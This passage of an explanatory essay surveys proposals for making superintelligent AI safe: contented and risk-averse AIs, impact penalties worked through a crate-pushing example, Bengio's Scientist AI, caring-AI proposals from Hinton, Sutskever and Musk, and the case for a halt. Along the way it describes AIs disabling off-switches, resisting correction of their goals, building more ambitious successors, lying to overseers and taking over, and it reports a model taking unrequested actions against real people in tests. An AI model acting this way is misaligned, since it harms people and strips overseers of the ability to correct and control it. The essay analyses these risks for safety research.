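Yudkowsky expects companies to replace such an AI with a more profitable one, and his post for MIRI says others would carry on even if OpenAI gave up. He also thinks persistence comes from the same training as skill. OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding lines of reasoning that ended in right answers, and the model learned to notice its mistakes and try other approaches. He compares the model to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without feeling anything. Programmers could make a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain, but that version wouldn't be simpler to build.

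This is a strong forecast of what competing companies will do, and OpenAI's very persistent research model is some evidence for it. But it gives no reason to think an easygoing AI would be dangerous, and new laws could change what companies find profitable.

Yudkowsky also worries that an AI designed to do only enough to meet its goal might build another that does as much as it can. Suppose an AI accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of producing a thousand paperclips. It could run a small factory for a week, or it could build a second AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. Both plans meet the threshold, and the goal gives the AI no reason to prefer the factory.

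A contented AI could therefore build a dangerous successor, but it might equally run the factory, especially if designing an AI took more work. Yudkowsky and Soares make a bolder claim in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. They imagine a large international project that penalises an AI in training whenever it does more than a task needs, and predict that this would produce a "surface patch" that wouldn't last in a superintelligence. Their main reason is that a mind that just pursues a goal has a simpler structure than one that makes a limited effort and never builds anything that tries harder. This is plausible, but it is a prediction that can't yet be tested, because no superintelligence exists.

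An AI with a modest goal can also keep working on it endlessly. *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the same website, describes an AI that only wants a particular car to be red. It could keep trying to become more certain of the colour and keep building defences against anyone who might repaint the car. Or suppose an AI scores 1 if a thousand paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and is 99.9% sure of its count. Equipment that raised this to 99.99% would add 0.0009 to its expected score. If the AI cared only about maximizing its expected score, it would take people's farmland to get that equipment. So capping the goal isn't enough unless the AI is also willing to accept an expected score below the cap.

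Contentment looks more useful in weaker AIs, for which a takeover would be a gamble. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. Such an AI would have a reason to accept a modest deal with humans instead of risking everything on a takeover. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers find out which of an AI's unintended wishes are easy to grant, such as a high score from a grader, and grant them unless they catch the AI undermining their control. An AI that wanted nothing else would attempt a takeover only if it thought it was more likely to win than the developers were to keep their promise.

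Finding out what an AI wants may be difficult. In the post's trial of the procedure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. The AI might also have a more ambitious goal, which it could pursue with fewer distractions once its easily satisfied wishes were met. The post acknowledges that the method wouldn't keep AIs vastly more powerful than humanity from taking control. Risk aversion has a similar limit, because it wouldn't deter an AI that was certain of winning.

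### How an impact penalty works

An impact penalty lowers an AI's score for changing the world more than its task requires, which could make the last 0.0009 not worth pursuing. In an example from Arbital's *Low impact*, people tell an AI to paint all cars pink. The AI might release tiny self-copying machines that paint the cars and then keep copying themselves. An impact penalty would give it a reason to find a less drastic method.

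Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's utility as

U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R measures how much it changes the world, and μ is the weight on that change. They put a limit on u but none on R, so that success at the task can't make up for an enormous impact. The attraction is that nobody has to list all the things the AI mustn't do. However, designers still have to choose a baseline to compare the world with, a measure of deviation from it, and the weight. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe problems with all three choices.

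If an AI's side effects are measured against the world as it was at the start, the AI is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Armstrong and Levinstein instead use the world as it would have been if the AI had never been switched on. But suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change. After collecting the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back.

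Armstrong and Levinstein suggest measuring the deviation by describing the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest change that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. They hope that an AI couldn't gain great power without changing some of these facts.

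The penalty's weight is hard to set safely. If it is too high, the AI does nothing, and if it is too low, the AI ignores the penalty. Designers could start with a high weight and reduce it gradually until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might stay idle for a million reductions and become dangerous at the next one, with no useful setting in between.

### The formula, and a crate in a corner

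Turner and colleagues measure an action's impact by what the agent could still do afterwards. Breaking a vase interferes with every aim that involves vases, and damaging a factory's equipment interferes with making anything the equipment could produce. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent auxiliary goals that it doesn't have to pursue and penalizes it for actions that change how well it could pursue them.

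Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then did its best at that goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. With N auxiliary goals,

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Q_N(s, ∅)

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward R minus a weighted share of the penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

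The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. If a robot expects people to switch it off, hiding from them makes it better able to reach its goals, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty. Penalizing gains also works against instrumental convergence, because an agent that gathers resources becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

In one example, a room is three squares wide and four high. A crate stands against the left wall, one square above the bottom corner, and a robot stands in the square directly above it. The robot can push the crate but can't pull it, and it earns 1 point for reaching the crate's starting square.

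The robot can push the crate down in one move, but this leaves the crate in the corner permanently because the robot can't get behind it to push it out. Or the robot can walk round and push the crate up from below, which takes five moves but lets the robot push it back later.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and reaching either goal in n moves is worth 0.99ⁿ. The table compares pushing the crate down with waiting one move.

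| Auxiliary goal | Moves needed after waiting (including the wait) | Moves needed after pushing (including the push) | Value after waiting | Value after pushing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate one square above its starting place | 6 | impossible | 0.941 | 0 | 0.941 |
| Robot in the top right corner | 4 | 5 | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.010 |
| Total | | | 1.902 | 0.951 | 0.951 |

The penalty divided by the scale is 0.951 ÷ 1.902, or 0.50. With λ = 0.67, the default weight in the original experiments, the quick way scores

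1 − 0.67 × 0.50 ≈ 0.67

On the slow way, each step changes the auxiliary values by only about 1% of their total, and the five penalties add up to about 0.03. The robot gets its point four moves later, which reduces the point's value to 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. The slow way therefore scores about 0.93, and the robot walks round. Without the penalty, the fast way would score 1 and the slow way 0.96, so the robot would jam the crate in the corner. It would do the same with a λ of 0.05, when the fast way scores about 0.98 and the slow way about 0.96.

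### The experiments and later work

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, one of which had a crate like this. The others involved a person pacing, an off-switch, a vase on a conveyor belt, and a pallet the robot was supposed to leave alone. An ordinary learning agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the person and disabled the off-switch. An agent that had the full penalty and planned nine steps ahead got the best result in all five worlds.

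The designers hadn't told the agent what counted as a side effect. They normally gave it 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, but found that as few as five could be enough. This surprising result supports their idea that an agent which keeps its options open for some goals tends to keep them open for others. But the worlds were tiny, the planning agents had perfect models of them, and doing nothing was always possible.

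In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner also reports cautious behaviour in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Oliver Habryka supported Turner's work in a grant recommendation quoted in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, but thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of AI alignment.

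*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents built on language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The method penalizes an action when the overseers score it very differently from a cautious default, such as deferring to a human. It raises the penalty's weight after a harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones. In a modified programming test, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent that was working against them. In a set of text games, the method greatly reduced unethical acts while the agent still scored well.

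This makes choosing the weight less of a guess. But the method controls the average rate of harmful outcomes and learns from each one, so it is better suited to mistakes in computer code than to a takeover, after which there might be nobody left to raise the weight.

### How an AI could cause harm despite a penalty

An agent can spread a large effect over several steps that each seem minor. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that people will switch off in two steps unless it disables the switch. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and that each step is worth 0.996 times the one before, so staying on forever is worth 250. If it disables the switch now, it keeps that 250. If it waits, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, although the switch determines nearly all of the robot's future.

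Their remedy is to imagine both futures several steps ahead, with the robot doing nothing after its first action. The robot is then on in one future and off in the other, so the penalty is large. Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot deciding whether to jump would have to imagine doing nothing in mid-air, so it would overestimate the danger of a jump it could land safely.

Small effects can also add up across many AIs. If each of 6,000 AIs warmed the Earth by a thousandth of a degree, together they would warm it by 6 °C, enough to threaten the world's ecosystems. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a fix for the general problem, but they call it a patch and worry about problems nobody has thought of.

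An AI might also hand its work to another agent. The formula penalizes an agent for changes in what it could do itself, so it can miss changes in what a second agent could do, as *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains. Counting the second agent's abilities as well is hard because designers would have to define in advance what counts as an agent. An impact penalty therefore might not prevent a contented AI from building a more ambitious successor, which makes that worry more serious.

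A more basic problem is that the penalty tracks the AI's abilities rather than human welfare. Suppose a person is asleep in the room next to the crate. If neither auxiliary goal involves her, an action that kills her without changing the robot's options has a penalty of zero. Random goals worked in the grid worlds because they covered every state of a very small world. Designers could add many goals that depend on people being alive and well, but choosing and defining those goals would bring back much of the difficulty the penalty was supposed to avoid.

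Other measures can also fail to distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It might choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight λ wouldn't help, because the measure counts poison and oxygen the same way. The AI would also have a reason not to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost.

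Finally, doing nothing isn't always safe. A self-driving car that stopped steering on a motorway would probably crash. People who depended on an AI to run their farms and power grid could die if it stopped. A penalty that compared the AI's actions with doing nothing would then treat their deaths as the normal course of events.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an AI that wouldn't pursue goals, which would make a penalty on its actions unnecessary. Their "Scientist AI" would develop explanations of what it observed and answer questions with probabilities. If someone asked whether a planned factory would poison a river, it would estimate the chance without preferring either outcome. Bengio hopes such a system could help with research and check other AIs' proposed actions, so that people could block those too likely to cause harm.

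The main objection is that people could easily turn a good predictor into something that acts. They could ask it which of a thousand plans was most likely to make them rich, carry out that plan, and ask again. A simple program could do this without them. The predictor might still have no goal, but the combined system would pursue one, and that goal might give no weight to human survival.

Companies would have a reason to build such combinations. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that passivity conflicts with usefulness, comparing a passive AI to a screwdriver that stops turning screws when someone puts it down. This is a serious problem for the proposal, though it comes from what people would do with the predictor. If developers could build an AI without goals, it wouldn't look for ways to escape their control.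 They would also have to make sure that training hadn't given it goals by accident.

### Limiting an AI's effects and protecting people

Even a perfect limit on an AI's effects would prevent harm only from that AI. People would still need protection from other dangers, and a strict limit could stop the AI from providing it.

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this with an asteroid heading for Earth. If people asked a single low-impact AI to aim a laser that could deflect the asteroid, it wouldn't aim the laser, because saving the planet would be a huge change. Everyone might die even though the AI itself did no harm.

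They suggest getting around this with two AIs. One calculates the laser's horizontal aim and the other its vertical aim, and each is designed to consider only situations in which the other is switched off. In those situations the laser would miss because it lacked the other coordinate, so each AI can give the right answer while expecting little impact. When people use both answers, the laser hits the asteroid. The trick fails if the AIs can move around and discover each other. Because the AIs only do the calculation, people must still notice the asteroid, decide to deflect it, and set up the arrangement in time.

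Designers could also leave an AI's advice out of the penalty, so that it can tell people how to save themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein think the penalty could still block the AI's other ways of influencing the world. But the advice itself might be dangerous, because the penalty wouldn't apply to it.

Suppose one company builds a superintelligence designed to change very little in the world, and a rival later builds one without that limit. Stopping the unrestricted AI would greatly change the world's future, so the restricted one would have a reason not to intervene. People would then be as exposed to the rival's AI as if the first had never been built.

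The careful company could make an exception to let its AI stop dangerous rival AIs. But it would have to define which AIs were dangerous and how much force its AI could use against them. If the company got this wrong, its AI might treat any company with a powerful computer as a threat, or do too little to stop a real threat.

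## Proposals to make a superintelligence care about people, and the proposal not to build one

An AI designed to change very little wouldn't stop someone else's AI from killing people, but one that wanted people to live would have a reason to. Several well-known AI researchers and executives have therefore proposed building a superintelligence that cares about humans, or at least finds them interesting. Others think that nobody knows how to do this yet, and that people shouldn't build a superintelligence until somebody does.

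### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, set out his proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He expects any smart AI agent to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Omohundro predicted much the same in 2008. Hinton thinks trying to keep such systems submissive will fail, because a much smarter AI could manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*).

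A baby controlling its mother is the only case Hinton knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He wants developers to give AIs "maternal instincts", so that the AIs protect people even when they could easily push people aside. At a later talk in Toronto, he said that AIs should care more about people than about themselves, and that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*.

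He also thinks that most caring AIs wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is a good argument, since an agent that cares about something has a reason to go on caring about it. But an AI would have the same reason to keep an instinct that was slightly wrong. If it cared about keeping people calm, for example, it might resist developers who wanted it to care about people's freedom too.

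Hinton says it isn't clear to him how to do any of this technically. illuminem describes how hormones such as prolactin and oxytocin turn mammals that avoid infants into ones that can't resist caring for them, but a computer program has no obvious counterpart to these hormones. Futurism doubts that a maternal instinct exists in a form anyone could measure or copy. That objection may be too strong, because most human parents do look after their children, whatever the cause. But part of the cause is social pressure, as Hinton mentioned, and a superintelligence more powerful than everyone around it might not feel any.

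Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that developers should hard-wire "submission to humans" and "empathy", along with simpler rules such as not running people over. Hinton expects a smarter AI to get around submission, but an AI that had submission as one of its goals would have no reason to do so. Their proposals are more similar than they seem, since both require a way to give an AI a goal and be sure that the AI keeps it.

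### Care without choice

Hinton's friend Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thinks motherhood is the wrong way to frame the problem. She wants AI to preserve human dignity and agency. She also regards AI as a tool. That view doesn't help much with a superintelligence that has its own goals, but her objection to putting people in the position of a baby doesn't depend on it.

An AI mother could overrule people the way a mother overrules a child who runs towards a road. It could decide that mountaineering, alcohol or elections were too dangerous and put a stop to them. Human children grow up and start making these decisions themselves, but people might never catch up with a superintelligence. On one of his slides in Toronto, Hinton described AI mothers as wanting humans to achieve "their full but rather limited potential".

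The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes a better kind of care in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*. She casts humans as the parents and AIs as the children, but her account of good parenting would also apply with the roles reversed. She says good carers pass on what they know while giving children a safe place to experiment and form their own goals, including ones the parents dislike. Carers don't bargain for anything in return, because they come to count the other person's interests among their own. Unlike trade, such care would protect people who had nothing useful to offer.

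Developers would find respect for people's choices harder to specify than keeping people alive. An AI would have to decide when somebody was choosing freely, and what to do when one person's choice endangered another. Someone who mainly wants their family to live might still accept an overprotective AI as far better than an indifferent one, but they couldn't change their mind later. The Irish news site TechCentral.ie quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants partly because "you can't fire your mother", but people also couldn't get rid of a superintelligence that turned out to be a bad mother.

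Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AIs than try to instil human values in AIs. This approach gives more weight to people's choices. However, a relationship lasts only while both sides want it, so the AI would still need a reason to want people around.

### Sutskever's care for sentient life

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should aim for an AI that reliably cares about all beings that can feel, not only humans.

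Sutskever thinks this may be easier because the AI will itself be sentient. He thinks people feel empathy partly because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, which is the most efficient way to do it. An AI might therefore extend its concern for itself to other beings that feel. Humans have some empathy for animals, although he admits one could argue that it isn't enough. Human activity probably drove the baiji, a Chinese river dolphin, to extinction, which would support that argument.

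The argument depends on the AI being sentient, which nobody knows how to check. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might not be conscious in the relevant sense. An AI that felt nothing could still model people accurately, but it would have no feelings of its own to extend to them.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions of them. If there were one quadrillion AIs and 8 billion humans, humans would make up only

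8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 8 millionths

of all sentient beings. Whether that is enough depends on how the superintelligence adds things up. If it gave every existing being an equal share of its resources, humans would get thousands of times more than the billionth that might be enough to keep them alive. But if it wanted as much good experience as possible in total, it might notice that the sunlight needed to feed one person could run many happy AIs. It would then have a reason to replace people, and it would do so because it cared about sentient life.

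Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but he wanted companies to have a short list of ideas to consider, with this one on it. He also worried that if a very powerful system pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly, people might not like what it did. He said he would like to cap the power of the strongest AIs but wasn't sure how.

Sutskever gave no training method either. He pointed out that evolution made people care about their standing with others, which is puzzling because no sense organ detects social standing and the brain has to work it out from many clues. He rejected one explanation, that evolution makes people care about whatever happens in a particular place in the brain, because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the half that remains. So evolution shows that a crude process can reliably produce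 a complicated kind of concern, but he knows of no good theory of how it did so, and developers can't yet copy it.

### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk's proposal relies on an AI's curiosity and doesn't require it to love anyone. In February 2026 he told Patel that the mission of his company xAI is to understand the universe, and that an AI with this mission would want to see what becomes of humanity. He finds Mars boring because it's mostly rocks, and thinks a curious AI would also find a world with people more interesting than one without them.

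His best argument is that killing everyone would gain the AI only a few more robots or solar panels, much like the ones it already had, while losing it all the information that humanity's future would have provided. This resembles Christiano's point about how little an AI would give up by sparing people, except that the AI's motive here is curiosity instead of kindness.

Patel replied that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. That seems to be the right comparison, because an AI that could remake the Earth would have more options than humans or bare ground. Musk answered that the AI would value variety, so it would want humans as well as many sorts of robot. If it divided its resources equally among a million interesting kinds of thing, humans would get a millionth, which might be plenty. But a superintelligence could probably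 think of far more than a million kinds, and humans might not be among those it chose.

Even an AI that was fascinated by humans might not need many of them. When a pollster estimates what share of a population holds some opinion, the typical error from a random sample of n people is at most about

0.5 ÷ √n

If the AI estimated a percentage from a random sample of a million people, the standard error would be at most 0.05 percentage points, and including the other 8 billion would hardly improve the estimate. The AI might need more people to watch a whole civilisation develop, but it could perhaps keep them on one continent and use the rest of the Earth for something else.

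A superintelligence curious about people might not need them alive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in history could preserve people's brains or keep a file recording where their atoms had been. A file wouldn't show what people would have done next, which Musk thinks the AI would want to know, but the AI might find that out by simulating them. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would need anything like curiosity to do research.

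Curiosity about people doesn't imply goodwill toward them, so a curious superintelligence might keep humanity going and still make people's lives terrible. Scientists who are curious about mice breed them and give them diseases, and a war can be more interesting to watch than a quiet village.

Musk said of his idea that "these things are only probabilities," and he doesn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. When Patel asked whether the best humans could hope for was to live like chimpanzees in protected zones, Musk said he would make a point of telling Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. He also wants tools that trace an AI's mistakes back to where they began in its training. Patel pointed out that an engine designed by an AI might obey the laws of physics while the AI lied to people about what it had built, so testing the AI's work against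 reality wouldn't show what the AI wanted.

The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* describes Musk as fairly unconcerned about human survival so long as AIs are conscious and intelligent. Musk told Patel that he was "very pro-human" and wanted humans to be "along for the ride". But AIs could achieve the goal he described, spreading intelligence and consciousness through the universe, without any humans.

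### Training an AI's character

Developers already try to give their models a good character. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models, a document describing the values it hopes they will have, including care for the people they talk to and for humanity. Claude models help write and rank example answers that fit the document, and Anthropic uses these to train later models.

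Anthropic admits that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character probably won't match the company's description of it. It therefore asks Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement, so that people can correct values that have gone wrong. This is a sensible precaution, and it means the company isn't relying on having made Claude care about people.

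A description of good character doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out most of the unrequested actions against real people in AISI's tests. But a bad result in a test with the hacking filters switched off doesn't show that the character training had no effect. Researchers would need to compare the model with one that hadn't had that training, and even this would only measure behaviour at today's level of ability.

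The philosopher Will MacAskill, whom the podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed about the design of AI personalities, wants other safeguards in addition to good character. He would make AIs very averse to risk, pay them for their work, and set up institutions through which humans and AIs could make contracts that both trusted. An AI that cared about people less than its makers hoped might then still find it worthwhile to cooperate. Like trade, this works best while the AI still needs something from people.

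### Why even slight care might be hard to install

Soares claims in *But why would the AI kill us?* that giving an AI slight but lasting care for people is almost as hard as aligning it fully. This can sound odd because it is natural to think of care as a matter of degree, and so to expect a little to be much easier to instill than a lot.

His view makes more sense if the difficulty is what the AI cares about. Suppose developers reward an AI when its users seem satisfied. While the AI is weak, the easiest way to satisfy users is to help them, so caring about their satisfaction looks like caring about them. A superintelligence might be able to produce the same signs of satisfaction with drugs, or with machines that imitate users. One commenter on Soares's post made the general point that something correlated with human welfare at low intelligence may stop being correlated with it at very high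 intelligence. Weakening the AI's goal wouldn't make it care about people.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It might work out the best possible day and make everyone repeat it forever. They don't think this could really happen, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right would probably notice the omission in time. They use the example to show that an AI can have most of a person's values without producing most of what the person wants.

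The care would also have to last. Suppose a company builds twenty generations of AI, each helping to design the next, and each has a 99% chance of passing its care on intact. The chance that the care survives all twenty steps is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

At 95% per step it falls to 36%. These percentages are made up, and the steps wouldn't be independent. Hinton's argument suggests the later steps might be safer than the early ones, since a capable AI that cared about people would work hard to keep its successors caring. But an early mistake could become permanent in the same way.

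The best reply to Soares is that AIs learn from human writing. To predict that text, a model has to learn what people want, what hurts them and how they think they ought to treat one another. Developers therefore don't have to explain human welfare from scratch, but they do have to get the model to act on what it has learned. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* includes the argument that if an AI goes wrong because companies cut corners under commercial pressure, it is more likely to care about people alongside other things than to have arbitrary goals. Such an AI might leave a gap in its Dyson swarm so that sunlight still reaches the Earth.

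Yudkowsky and Soares concede on the If Anyone Builds It website that developers wouldn't need to list every human desire and give each a weight. An AI could instead aim to do what people mean, and look to people for the details. They think humanity could probably build such an AI one day, but see no realistic chance of doing so with current methods, which produce systems whose workings nobody understands. They also think it matters more that the AI lets people correct it when they find a mistake, and that it would be hard to keep the AI willing to do this as it became more capable.

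Learning from human writing makes a superintelligence more likely to care about people to some degree, but that care might not be the right kind or might not last. An AI could understand what people want without wanting it for them, as a skilled swindler does. Soares may be overstating the difficulty, especially if people ask only to survive, but no one has a way to check whether an attempt to make a superintelligence care has succeeded.

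### The case for not building one yet

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares propose stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence. They restate the case on the book's website in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They want humanity to build superintelligence someday, once it understands far better how to do so. They say that trial and error works for most technologies, but a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

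Some people object that replacing humans with something smarter wouldn't be so bad. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has called it arrogant to think the human form should last forever. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about non-human minds too, but they expect an AI built in a hurry to fill the galaxies with things nobody enjoys and to wipe out any alien civilisations it reaches. If they are right, waiting would benefit future AIs that can feel as well as humans. The argument is weaker for someone who thinks a hastily built AI would probably be conscious and have a good life.

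Support for a ban extends beyond people who are nearly certain of disaster. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, and more recently said that he "optimistically" thinks it is below 15%. He also told an audience in Toronto that more powerful AI is inevitable because it is so useful. It is consistent for someone to want a ban, doubt that it will happen, and look for a way to survive without it.

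The Statement is an appeal and doesn't bind anyone, but MIRI has drafted a binding treaty. Under it, a group of countries led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, restrict some research, and track the specialised chips that training requires. No such treaty is in force. In 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, some companies paused particular projects and more people called for the industry to slow down, but there was no lasting halt.

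### Objections to a halt

Enforcement looks possible at present because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Li, in a debate about whether companies should share their models, pointed out that countries publish most nuclear physics but control uranium tightly. A treaty could similarly control chips and leave most computer science unrestricted.

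But better methods can reduce the number of chips needed. If they halved the computing power required each year, a system that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 100 after ten years. Sutskever expects current methods to stall and thinks superintelligence depends on new research into how machines learn, which he guesses will take 5 to 20 years. If he is right, a limit on computing power might not prevent the most important discovery. Inspectors would then have to monitor researchers as well as chips, which would be much more intrusive.

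Rivalry is a harder problem. Hinton said that if he had never worked on AI, progress might have been delayed by "a week or two" (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). A company that stops on its own may likewise just hand the lead to a less careful competitor. If every government believed that any superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, none would want to win the race. But a government that put the risk at 10% and greatly feared a rival's victory might race anyway. A treaty therefore depends on governments agreeing at least roughly about the danger, and on inspectors who can catch cheats.

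Andrew Ng, who co-founded the education company Coursera, rejects the idea that AI is becoming a separate species that could take over, and he accuses leading AI companies of spreading fear to get laws against models that anyone can download and use for free. Restrictions could help large companies shut out smaller ones, so the design of a ban matters, but a warning can be true even if it serves the interests of the company giving it. Hinton is also suspicious of the companies, but he favors regulation. He compares it to a car's steering wheel, while the industry compares it to the brakes.

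The researcher Tim Dettmers argues that physical limits on computing may slow progress before superintelligence arrives. If so, a ban on superintelligence would be mostly unnecessary, but people would also give up very little under it, provided it still allowed ordinary AI.

If superintelligence is possible, not building it could mean giving up very large benefits. Hinton himself expects AI to bring new drugs and much better cancer treatment. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, then counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would need a reduction of about 7.5 points. Hinton's estimate of the risk could therefore justify several years'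 delay if the time made superintelligence much safer, but a 1% risk could justify only about a year, even if the delay removed the risk completely. Most medical research could continue during a halt, so waiting would lose fewer lives than these figures suggest.

### Why people have to act before the system exists

California could ban lead ammunition, see that condors were still being poisoned, and try something else. People can correct mistakes this way only while they remain in charge. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop anyone from changing those goals, so people might be stuck with whatever values it had when they lost the power to correct it.

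Tests on weaker AIs can't fully solve this. Sutskever now puts more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people can see what it does and adapt. He predicts that companies will become much more cautious, and governments more willing to act, once AI feels powerful to the people working on it. Gradual release gives people more chances to learn, and they learned a good deal from the incidents of 2026. But it helps only if each step is small enough that people could still recover from a mistake, and nobody knows in advance which step would be too large.

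A treaty would also have to take effect before anyone built a superintelligence. Inspectors can shut down a building full of chips, but they may not be able to shut down a superintelligence that has already copied itself elsewhere, and a government that owned one might no longer fear the other signatories. Countries that halted too late might therefore have no way to enforce the treaty. If they halted too early, they could resume work later, although officials who had gained power from the ban might be slow to give it up.
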